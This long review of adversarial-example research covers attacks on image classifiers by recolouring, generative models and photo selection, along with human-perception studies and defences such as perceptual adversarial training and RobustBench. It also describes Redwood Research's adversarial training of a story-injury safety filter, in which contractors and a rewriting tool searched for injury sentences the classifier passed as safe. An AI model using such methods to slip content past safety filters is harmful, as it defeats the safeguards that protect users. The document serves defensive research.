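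Bhattad and colleagues tested whether people noticed the changes by showing 598 online workers pairs of original and altered photographs for three seconds and asking which was realistic. Workers chose the altered one 42.7% to 47.6% of the time for four versions of the colour attack and 40.6% to 43.3% for four versions of the texture attack, where guessing would give 50%. For two ordinary norm-bounded attacks, they chose it 50.6% and 49.7% of the time. The paper's text gives the highest figure for the colour attack and the highest for the texture attack as averages, but the actual averages are about 45% and 42%.

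More realistic versions of the colour attack were less effective against JPEG compression, a simple defence that smooths away fine changes. After compression, 38% of images from the most convincing version, which kept the most true colours, still fooled the network, compared with 52% from the least convincing version.

### Editing a face until its label changes

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues let the attacker change only named attributes of a face. They used networks that redraw a photograph according to a few numerical settings, such as glasses and age, and followed the gradient to find settings that mislead a classifier. The classifier they attacked sorted faces into male and female with 99.7% accuracy. On 500 test faces, changing only the glasses lowered accuracy to 52%, changing only age lowered it to 35%, and changing only nose shape lowered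 it to 14%. Changing three attributes at once lowered it to between 1% and 3%.

Trying ten random settings lowered accuracy much less than the gradient search did, leaving it at 89% to 96% for the single attributes. Engstrom and colleagues found the reverse for rotations, where ten random tries worked better than the gradient. But with a second editing network and five attributes, random tries lowered accuracy more, to 32.8% compared with 70.4% for the gradient search.

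These figures count every changed answer as an error, which assumes that the edited face still belongs to its original class. That assumption is doubtful for this task because age and nose shape affect whether people take a face for a man's or a woman's. The attributes for the second network also included a moustache, and many people may, like the classifier, change their answer when one is added to a woman's face.

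Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, used StyleGAN, a generator with two kinds of input. Its style inputs control large features, such as the viewpoint or the furniture in a bedroom, and its noise inputs control fine detail. The attack changes either kind of input in small steps, using the sign of the gradient as FGSM does with pixels. It stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the image, which took about four to nine steps on average. Most of the starting images came from StyleGAN, but the attack can also start from a photograph, once the attacker has found inputs that closely reproduce it.

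Poursaeed and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly than most. Three workers looked at each of 4,800 attack images of scenes, cars or cats, and the majority agreed with the intended label 99.2% of the time. They also attacked a male-or-female classifier, and noted that some men lost their beards and some women's faces became more masculine. The label check did not include these faces, where the true class was most likely to have changed.

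Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by several points. Surprisingly, when Poursaeed and colleagues added their own attack images to the training data, accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5% on scenes and from 95.7% to 96.2% on faces. Accuracy on attack images of the same kind rose from zero to 78.4% on scenes and 83.6% on faces. Poursaeed and colleagues argue that their images help because they resemble real ones, and they excluded from training any image that took more than ten steps to make. Training on images made with Song and colleagues' method, which they found less realistic, lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

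That contrast supports their explanation, but the gains are small, about half a point, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. It also does not compare the results with training on the same number of unaltered StyleGAN images, so the extra images might have helped even if they had not fooled the classifier.

### Photographs that need no editing

An attacker can avoid all doubt about realism by looking for photographs that a classifier gets wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had already labelled or tagged. They discarded every picture that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly or for which either network gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear pictures of a single object by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained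 after the network filter and 1,452 after a further filter for variety, and 80 went into the final collection. That collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on these images, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90%. Ordinary classifiers score about 90% or more on the usual pictures of the same classes. Networks of other designs also failed, so the difficulty was not limited to the two networks used as filters. Many errors seemed to come from the background or from loose associations, such as snow with shovels or hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

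The 2.17% score does not measure accuracy on everyday photographs, because the filter removed the easy images. About 11% of the downloaded dragonfly images passed the filter. The score shows how far an attacker can lower accuracy just by selecting images, which is the test set attack that Gilmer and colleagues had described a year earlier. Adversarial training against small perturbations did not help, with a score of 1.68%. Better network designs helped more, and the larger version of DeiT, a design from late 2020, reached 28.2%.

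Whether to call such pictures adversarial examples is partly a matter of taste. Someone chose them because they cause errors rather than designing them to do so, but the classifier's owner faces the same problem either way.

### Diffusion models

In the 2020s, diffusion models replaced GANs in most new attacks of this type. They can produce realistic pictures of almost anything. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it creates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing it over many steps. In *ScoreAdv* (2025), after the model removes some noise at each step, the attacker uses the target classifier's gradient to shift the unfinished picture towards the wrong label.

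Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, describe three others, all of which start from a real photograph:

- DiffAttack alters the compressed version of the photograph that the diffusion model works on, and uses the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate, to hold the layout in place.
- ACA converts the photograph into a code and searches nearby codes, using a shortcut to avoid computing the gradient through every denoising step.
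- AdvPP draws images at random from a distribution that is the product of two others. One favours images that the classifier gives the wrong label, and the other favours images close in meaning to the original.

Some attacks of this kind use an ℓp norm to limit how much the code changes, rather than the pixels. GANs also remain in use. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) searches the codes of a class-conditional GAN, as Song and colleagues did, but uses a population of candidate codes that improves over many generations.

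### Do people notice?

Many of these papers claim that their images look natural, and some claim that nobody would notice a change. Fazlija and colleagues found the evidence for these claims weak. Some researchers, including Joshi and colleagues, had not evaluated image quality at all. Others had used only automatic measures, and the studies with human viewers had gaps in their design.

They began with a definition. Take a photograph x with one correct label, which the classifier f gets right, and a transformation that no ℓp limit on the pixels describes. The result x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if

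1. people most often give x′ the same label as x,
2. f gives x′ a different label,
3. the average human rating of how modified x′ looks differs from the average for unaltered photographs by no more than a tolerance Δ.

This is much narrower than the strict sense of "unrestricted". It excludes the images that Song and colleagues generated from scratch, because they have no original. It also excludes any image that looks altered, even if its subject is clear. Hosseini and Poovendran's green horse under a pink sky is a semantic adversarial example by their definition but fails the third condition here.

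Fazlija and colleagues ran six attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs. The study had 346 participants, with a separate group for each attack. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could pick out edited pictures. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful attack images in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further items checked whether participants were paying attention.

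An attack passed the statistical test only if the data showed that real and altered images differed by less than 0.2 points on average. Failing to find a difference was not enough, because a study that is too small can miss a real one.

| Attack | Type | Success against the network (%) | Rating of real images | Rating of attack images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
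| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| Hue and saturation shift | Colour | 14.2 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| Bhattad's colour attack | Colour | 30.8 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

No attack passed, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance. The attack with that gap fooled the network only 8% of the time. Natural Color Fool succeeded most often and was the easiest to notice, although it takes its colours from real photographs. The two colour attacks designed to look natural were easier to notice than the crude hue shift. This may be partly because participants saw only successful images, and the hue shift succeeded mainly on photographs that needed little change.

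Participants knew that some pictures were altered and had just practised spotting them, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice less. The attacks also targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Fazlija and colleagues accept that this may have forced heavier changes. The choice of target could explain some of the difference between their result for Bhattad's colour attack and the near-even split in the original study, which used an undefended network and a three-second viewing time. Fazlija's team found almost no relation between how real an image looked and how many other networks it fooled. But those images all came from attacks on the adversarially trained network, so this finding can't show how visible the changes would be in attacks on an undefended one.

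The study also does not test the first condition of its definition, because participants rated whether a picture was modified but did not say what it showed. This matters most for ACA, whose images Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. For the other attacks, a visible alteration does not mean that the object has become unrecognisable, and some attackers, such as the person pirating a boxing broadcast in Gilmer and colleagues' example, have no need to hide the alteration. The ratings refute the claim that these attacks go unnoticed, at least when the target is a hardened network, but they do not show how often the images keep their original label. The best evidence on labels is still the worker votes that Song and colleagues and Poursaeed and colleagues collected for images of digits, faces, scenes, cars and cats.

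Automatic measures were a poor substitute for the participants, who cost about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight common measures of image quality into one score, and Natural Color Fool ranked first. One of the eight was closely related to the Fréchet Inception Distance, which the 2021 ImageNet competition had used to score naturalness. Part of the mismatch with the participants' ratings may be a statistical artefact, since such distances tend to be larger when fewer images are compared, and Natural Color Fool had produced about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only about 240. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated each picture on the same scale as the participants, did better on the colour attacks, recognising at least 89% of their images as altered, but it recognised only 29% of AdvPP's.

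## Defences against attacks not known in advance (2019 to 2022)

An attacker without a norm limit can choose the kind of attack after the defender has finished training. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a network on images that an attack had recoloured. The network correctly classified 69.3% of newly recoloured images. Against four other attacks, including one that bends the image slightly, its accuracy was 0.2% or less. From 2019, several groups looked for defences that would also work against attacks not used in training.

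### Training on several attacks at once

The most direct approach is to train on more kinds of attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) ran all their attacks against each training image. In the "max" version, the network learned only from the most damaging result, and in the "avg" version it learned from all of them. The attacks included ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, Engstrom's rotations and shifts, and changes measured by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image.

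Both versions of joint training did better than single-attack training when the attacker could pick the worst attack for each image, but they did not match separate networks each trained against one attack. On MNIST, one such network kept 91.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes and another kept 94.6% against rotations and shifts. If the same digits were hard in both cases, a single network could have kept 91.4% against an attacker who chose between the two. The jointly trained "max" network kept 83.8%. On CIFAR-10, separate networks kept 71.0% against ℓ∞ changes and 66.2% against ℓ1 changes, while a jointly trained network kept 61.1% against both. Joint training usually added 5% to 10% error, and training time grew in proportion to the number of attacks.

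Training on all three norms at once went much worse. The resulting MNIST networks kept only about 50% accuracy, partly because they had learned to make the attacks used in training fail while remaining vulnerable to others. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0, and an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise them only to 0.3, so the networks learned to ignore values below that. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels well past 0.3, but the loss stays flat until they get there, so gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow. Attacks that used only the network's predictions succeeded because they didn't need the gradient.

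Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict between defending against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks is unavoidable in a simple artificial problem. Each input has one number that usually indicates the label and many others that are each weakly correlated with it. An ℓ1 attacker can use its whole budget to reverse the one strong number, which defeats a classifier that relies on it. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak number slightly, which is enough to reverse their total and defeat a classifier that relies on them. Averaged over both attacks, no classifier does better than one that always gives the same answer. Real images are much more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh did not claim that the proof applies to them.

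An attacker can also combine attacks that a network has been trained to resist separately. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on networks trained against two attacks, one that rotates and shifts the image and one that makes an ℓ∞ change. When they used part of the attack budget for the first and the rest for the second, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

### Networks that ignore too much

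A defender might instead train the network to ignore a very wide range of changes, hoping that most future attacks will fall within that range. The danger is that some of those changes alter what the image shows.

Even ordinary networks ignore changes that should affect the label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It turns a picture into a long list of numbers and can reconstruct the picture exactly from that list, but it uses only 1,000 of the numbers to choose a label. They combined these 1,000 numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as ResNet-18,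 a standard network, and they used a gradient search to find the same failure in the conventional ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues used the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for images altered so that the true label changes but the network's answer stays the same, the reverse of the usual case. Their 2019 paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training networks to resist norm-bounded perturbations makes them more vulnerable to such images.

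Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured this effect on MNIST. For each digit, their program looked for the most similar digit of another class, using small rotations and shifts to line the two up, and then changed the first digit towards the second within a norm limit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues had used for training, the attack succeeded on 21% of the digits. With a budget of 0.4, it succeeded on 37% when the program changed the digits and 88% when one of the researchers edited them by hand.

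Of the digits that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network assigned the new label to 33%, and a network trained with PGD at the same budget assigned it to none. These samples are small because the program altered only 100 digits for each norm and many of them kept their labels. But the pattern also appeared across a series of networks trained with increasing budgets. Networks that were more robust to norm-bounded changes assigned the new label less often when a digit had become a different one.

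One certified defence had a proof that covered 87% of test digits for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found no mistake in the proof. On their 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers on 63%. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with them on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing. In these cases the network was wrong because the guarantee required it to give the same answer after the digit had changed.

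Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem because MNIST contains few ambiguous digits. Its digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so a network can ignore changes of 0.4 and still label the whole test set correctly. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

So far this result mainly concerns MNIST, the only dataset on which networks had achieved strong resistance to large norm-bounded changes. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off on other datasets, citing earlier evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the common budget of 8/255, can mislead people on CIFAR-10.

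They also proved that no easy choice of distance measure avoids the trade-off. Suppose a measure always placed an image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different one. A program could then classify every new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and giving it the label of the nearest. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

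### Attacks held out of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) turned Gilmer and colleagues' idea of held-out transformations into a standard test, ImageNet-UA. Tom Brown, a co-author, had helped to organise the bird-or-bicycle contest.

The test used six held-out attacks. Four were new:

- JPEG changes the numbers that a compressed image file stores in place of pixels.
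- Fog adds patches of artificial fog.
- Snow adds snowflakes, whose brightness and direction the attacker chooses.
- Gabor covers the image with a striped texture.

The other two were an ℓ1 attack and a smoothed version of Xiao and colleagues' bending attack. All six use the network's gradient to choose how to change the image, so they are stronger than random distortions. In the snow attack, for example, faint flakes chosen this way could fool a network more often than heavy random snowfall.

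Attacks differ in strength, so Kang and colleagues scored each defence relative to what was achievable. For each attack they chose six strengths and calculated

100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies of networks trained on that attack)

A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as networks trained on that attack. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

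The tests used 100 of the ImageNet classes. A network with normal training scored 14.0 on the held-out attacks. Adversarial training with ℓ2 changes raised this to 50.7, even though the training included no snow or stripes. With ℓ∞ training, a larger budget helped only up to a point. When the budget rose from 4 to 32 steps on the 256-level scale, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the score on the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Testing only against ℓ∞ attacks would have made the network trained with the larger budget look safer. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training and scored only 0.2 higher, at 50.9.

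Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the test for a 2023 revision of the same paper. They added many new attacks, chose eight for the main score, and reported plain average accuracy, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. One of the eight overlays the image with rings like wood grain, and another scatters coloured polygons over it. On the full set of ImageNet classes, a normally trained ResNet-50 scored 1.6%. Training on ℓ∞ changes raised this to 10.0%, and training on ℓ2 changes to 13.9%.

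Newer networks did better without any adversarial training. DINOv2, trained on a very large collection of images, scored about 27%, and ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 19.2%. General progress in computer vision had therefore brought some resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but an attacker free to use any method could still have beaten ConvNeXt-V2-large with a small ℓ∞ perturbation, which reduced its accuracy to zero.

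Holding attacks out of training makes this a better test of defences against an unrestricted attacker than the earlier ones. It is still lenient, because every attack starts from a given photograph and stays within a budget, and the list of attacks is public. A real attacker can study the finished network and devise an attack that is not on the list. Kang and colleagues did not claim to cover every possible attack.

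### A learned measure of similarity

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to train against every change that people would not notice, whatever its kind. This is narrower than the unrestricted setting, because it leaves out obvious changes that keep the label. They kept the form of Mądry and colleagues' training but replaced the norm on pixels with LPIPS, the measure that the 2021 ImageNet competition used for similarity:

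d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of values that a neural network computes inside its layers when it processes image x, rescaled so that no layer dominates. Two images are close in LPIPS distance if the network computes similar values for both. For each training image, perceptual adversarial training (PAT) looks for the image within a fixed LPIPS distance that most increases the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on it. The network that measures the distance can be the classifier itself or a separate one.

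A study checked the LPIPS measure by showing online workers pairs of original and attacked images, one second each, and asking whether the two were the same. It collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack. LPIPS calculated with AlexNet, an older network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often workers noticed a difference.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 100 ImageNet classes. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstood all five attacks on it.

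| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Recolouring | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| PAT | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

The network trained with perceptual adversarial training (PAT) was not trained on any of the five attacks, yet it withstood all of them on nearly a third of the images. PAT lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 16.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the best PAT network withstood all the test attacks on 27.8% of images, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on all of those attacks with the "max" method, and took about a quarter as long to train.

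Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) had a smaller advantage over norm-based training on a wider range of attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues reported average accuracy of 46.4% for PAT and 31.5% for ℓ2 training against attacks that a network had not trained on. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran their eight attacks on a 100-class version of their test, PAT scored 26.2% and the best norm-trained network scored 22.6%.

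PAT was also weak against the type of attack it was designed for. Laidlaw and colleagues built a strong but slow attack that searches within the LPIPS limit, and it reduced the PAT network's accuracy to 2.4%. They had trained the network against a faster, rougher version of the same search.

That 2.4% is a failure of the classifier, but the distance measure, LPIPS, can also be wrong. If it gives a large distance to a change that people barely notice, training never covers that change. If it gives a small distance to a change that alters what the picture shows, training teaches the network to ignore the change, as happened with the MNIST digits. An attacker may be able to search for such errors because LPIPS is calculated by a neural network. Pictures made by Jacobsen and colleagues show that a network can produce exactly the same final outputs for two different objects. LPIPS also compares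 earlier layers, which should make a false match harder to find but does not rule one out. The high correlation in the workers' study is an average over known kinds of attack, so it is weak evidence about images designed to mislead the measure.

### Models that change after release

All these defences produce a network that stays the same once it is in use, so an attacker who finds one error can keep repeating it. That was why Goodfellow, in his 2019 research agenda, wanted models to keep changing.

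Adding randomness to the answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network draws its answer at random from the probabilities it computes, and gives a wrong label a higher probability than the right one for some image. The right label then has a probability below one half, so an attacker who keeps submitting that image succeeds more than half the time. Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model, random or not, is a "sitting duck". He expected that a model that changes would also need other protections, such as limiting access and abstaining when confidence is low.

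He had no complete method, and he acknowledged the main difficulty. Developers freeze a model before release so that they can test the version people will use, and because further training often makes a model unpredictably worse. A model that learned from its users' inputs would also give attackers a way to influence it. The proposal identifies a real gap in the other defences but does not explain how to make a changing model reliable.

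### A filter for injuries in stories

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to defend a text classifier against attackers who could write anything. Paul Christiano, one of the organisers of the bird-or-bicycle contest, had proposed the project. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure while a system is in use. They used a story in which someone gets hurt as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

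One language model generated the next sentence of a story from the previous three. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence described a character being injured or an injury getting worse. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. The classifier failed if it let through a sentence that did describe such harm. No program could reliably determine whether a sentence described an injury, so paid workers labelled the examples.

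The first version of the classifier trained on 166,210 labelled excerpts, most of them based on fan fiction. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked it in three rounds and added the results to the training data:

1. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier rated as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a large language model, reworded successful attacks, and the researchers kept the versions that still got through. This gave 12,514 more.
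3. Contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate.

Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts, so that any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount.

Ziegler and colleagues set a very cautious threshold, so the classifier rejected any sentence with an estimated chance of injury of about 0.2% or more. This also removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences. The loss hardly mattered, because the story model could always write another sentence, and people rated filtered and unfiltered sentences about equally good when comparing them. The researchers cautioned that other kinds of writing might not allow such a strict threshold.

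On ordinary text, adversarial training made no measurable difference. In a test of 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the classifier missed two both before and after training. The effect appeared only under attack:

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

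The 95% confidence interval for the 44-minute figure is 31 to 67 minutes, but the classifier had clearly become harder to fool. Examples that fooled the final version also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that training had removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

However, doubling the time it takes to find a failure is a small gain for a system meant never to fail. One person with the tool could still find about two failures an hour, even though the system failed on only about one in 50,000 excerpts in the ordinary test. An attacker may need only one success, as in the test set attack.

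The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten examples that had fooled each version of the classifier, without knowing which version each had fooled. The worst example against the first version was a conversation revealing that a character had lost a hand. The worst against the final version was a scene in the afterlife where a character sees her father, which implies that he has died too. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and there was only one rater. The contractors also tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers. The researchers found more blatant failures, which described injuries directly, when they used the tool themselves, so the mildness of the contractors' examples partly reflects how they searched.

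Ziegler and colleagues suggested that a larger classifier would do much better, since theirs had only 304 million parameters and probably missed many injuries because it did not understand the text, but they expected the basic problem to remain. They also tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks.

Outside critics questioned the project's choice of goal and the team's knowledge of earlier robustness research. A researcher who advised on the follow-up work replied that the unrestricted attacker was a deliberate goal, and that most research projects are not ambitious enough. The reply is convincing on the choice of goal. Limiting how many words the attacker could change would have made the problem easier to measure, but it would have excluded most of the ways a story can describe an injury.

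The adviser conceded more about the team's approach. The project had combined two hard problems, an attacker with no limits and a kind of failure that only people can recognise. Redwood cared mainly about the first and had chosen the second somewhat arbitrarily. The results support this criticism, because the contractors' later examples were often borderline, which made it hard to tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or the definition of injury was unclear. The adviser also agreed that the team had lost time because it was unfamiliar with the literature, including a few weeks on what turned out to be a known problem.

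After the paper, Redwood tried simpler tasks but still left the attacker unrestricted. It stopped this work after several months because it had made less progress than it wanted.

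## Why most research kept to norm-bounded attacks

Few researchers gave attackers as much freedom as Redwood did. Most work on adversarial examples kept the norm bound, both before and after the 2018 critique.

### How marginal the unrestricted work was

Nicholas Carlini's running list of papers on adversarial examples had more than 3,000 entries by 2021 and 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. These totals do not separate norm-bounded from unrestricted work, so the share of each has to be inferred from other sources.

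For their 2021 survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues identified more than 400 papers from three years at six leading venues. The survey has one short subsection on unrestricted attacks, with fewer than 20 of the survey's more than 450 references, and no subsection on defences against them. Akhtar and colleagues write that an "overwhelming majority" of the perturbations that attackers add to images are norm-bounded, but they give no count.

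*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of defences that became a standard reference. The paper lists 127 entries, of which 101 are for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks and 26 are for common corruptions, which involve no attacker. None is for rotation, recolouring or generated images. Little had changed by July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. All four tracks it used have an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit.

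Citations also reflect the field's focus on norm-bounded attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper on these attacks by Carlini and David Wagner, was by 2022 the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. Carlini considers citations a terrible measure of a paper's importance, but they do show which work received attention.

Research on defences against unrestricted attacks was more marginal than research on the attacks themselves. Recolouring, GANs and diffusion models each led to a series of attack papers, and the 2021 ImageNet competition drew thousands of submissions, all of them attacks. Only a few groups trained networks to withstand unseen attacks. Defence received more attention in the wider field of adversarial examples, where Akhtar and colleagues found that about 74% of papers at machine-learning venues and 40% at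 computer-vision venues dealt with it.

### Scoring without human judges

A norm limit makes scoring automatic. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under every allowed change, and they use budgets small enough that the true label should not change. To test a model, a user calls one function with the names of the dataset and the norm. The function runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and returns a percentage comparable with earlier results.

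An unrestricted attack needs people to confirm what each image shows, and their labels cannot be reused, because an attacker with full access makes new images for every model. Suppose attackers made one image for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs against each of the 98 models on RobustBench's main track, and three people checked each image, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest. That would take 2.94 million judgements and cost nearly £120,000 at roughly 4p each, about what the SCOOTER study paid per rating. A large company could afford that, but a university group would struggle to, and each new attack would add to the cost.

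This explains why there was no leaderboard for attackers who may submit anything, but not why there was none for rotation, since a program can try Engstrom and colleagues' 775 settings without a human judge. The held-out attacks of ImageNet-UA also ran automatically. But researchers had no general agreement on which changes these tests should include or how far each should go. Croce and colleagues took their norm budgets from earlier papers and started with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because researchers had studied them most. They planned to add other kinds of attack once these were "widely accepted in the community", and named attacks unseen during training as a candidate. Researchers therefore had to take up a new kind of attack before it could get a leaderboard, even though having one was among the better ways to interest them in it.

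*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a reader's commentary on a paper by Gilmer and colleagues, suggests a simpler reason. Small perturbations can be defined in one short equation, without knowledge of any application. The writer adds that papers about them are fun to read because a tiny change produces an absurd mistake that no person would make. The writer offers this as speculation, but the point about the equation agrees with the reasons the benchmark's creators gave.

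### Carlini's account of how norms became standard

In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) recalls that several papers before his 2017 paper with Wagner never defined what it meant for two images to be close, or used unusual distance functions. He and Wagner built an attack that worked with all the common norms, and he believes this played a fairly big part in making norms the usual way to construct attacks.

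He regrets that the paper mentioned no other kind of attack. In many security settings, he writes, an attacker can make very large changes or submit a new input. He thinks the paper should have said so and done more to encourage work on better distance functions, which he says the field still had not done very well five years later. LPIPS, the learned distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used, agreed well with people's judgements, but the network they trained with it was still vulnerable to strong attacks within the LPIPS limit.

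The 2017 attack used up to 10,000 gradient steps, repeated for twenty settings of a parameter. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini recalls that Mądry and his students soon replaced this with a simple limit on how much each pixel could change. He now thinks their version was better because it was simpler.

This is one participant's memory of his own influence, and he attributes most of the paper's success to luck and timing. He thinks someone else would have written it just as well. Security conferences also did not reward the approach at first. One rejected the paper, and a reviewer there said it should go to a machine-learning venue because it was not about computer security.

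### Gradients and guarantees

The available tools suited norm-bounded attacks. PGD follows a gradient and can easily return to the norm ball after each step. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks also use gradients, and one of these searches for the change with the smallest norm. The fourth, the Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs. For rotation, Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search did worse than a few random tries. But gradients worked well for bending images, choosing colour hints and searching a GAN's latent codes. A lack of suitable tools can therefore explain why researchers neglected some unrestricted attacks, but not all of them.

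RobustBench also excluded defences that its attacks could not measure reliably. A model on the leaderboard must have useful gradients, must give the same answer to the same image every time, and must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. The RobustBench paper cites the trivial defence from the bird-or-bicycle paper as an example of what such rules exclude. The rules would also exclude some genuine methods, such as Engstrom and colleagues' best defence against rotation, which had the network vote on randomly moved copies of the image.

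Proofs depend more heavily on the norm. A certified defence has to cover every allowed image, which requires a precise definition of the allowed images. Akhtar and colleagues report that most certified defences cover only one norm. They also describe work by Fischer and colleagues that certifies a network against ranges of rotation and shifting, so a proof can cover changes other than small perturbations if a few numbers describe them. But no formula describes every picture that people would call a bird, so a proof cannot cover all such pictures.

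### What RobustBench measured, and at what cost

On RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track, an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The leading model, from a 2024 paper, was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly, and 73.71% under the strongest known attack. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network now scores 44.04% under attack, and a normally trained network scores zero. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best score under attack is 42.66%.

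These scores have risen slowly. The top CIFAR-10 model in March 2021 scored 66.56%, and the record has gained about seven points since then. According to Bunzel, no model on that track dates from after 2024. This may be because researchers moved on or because fewer of them submitted their models.

Carlini says in the Cognitive Revolution interview that, as an attacker, he takes 70% robust accuracy to mean he should try four times. If each try uses a different photograph and fails independently 70% of the time, the probability that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

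The models also lose accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared them with normally trained networks and found an average loss of 7.6 points on the main CIFAR-10 track, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a network of a related design because no figure existed for the exact one, but all the ImageNet comparisons used the same design. Only two models did better than their normally trained counterparts, both by less than half a point.

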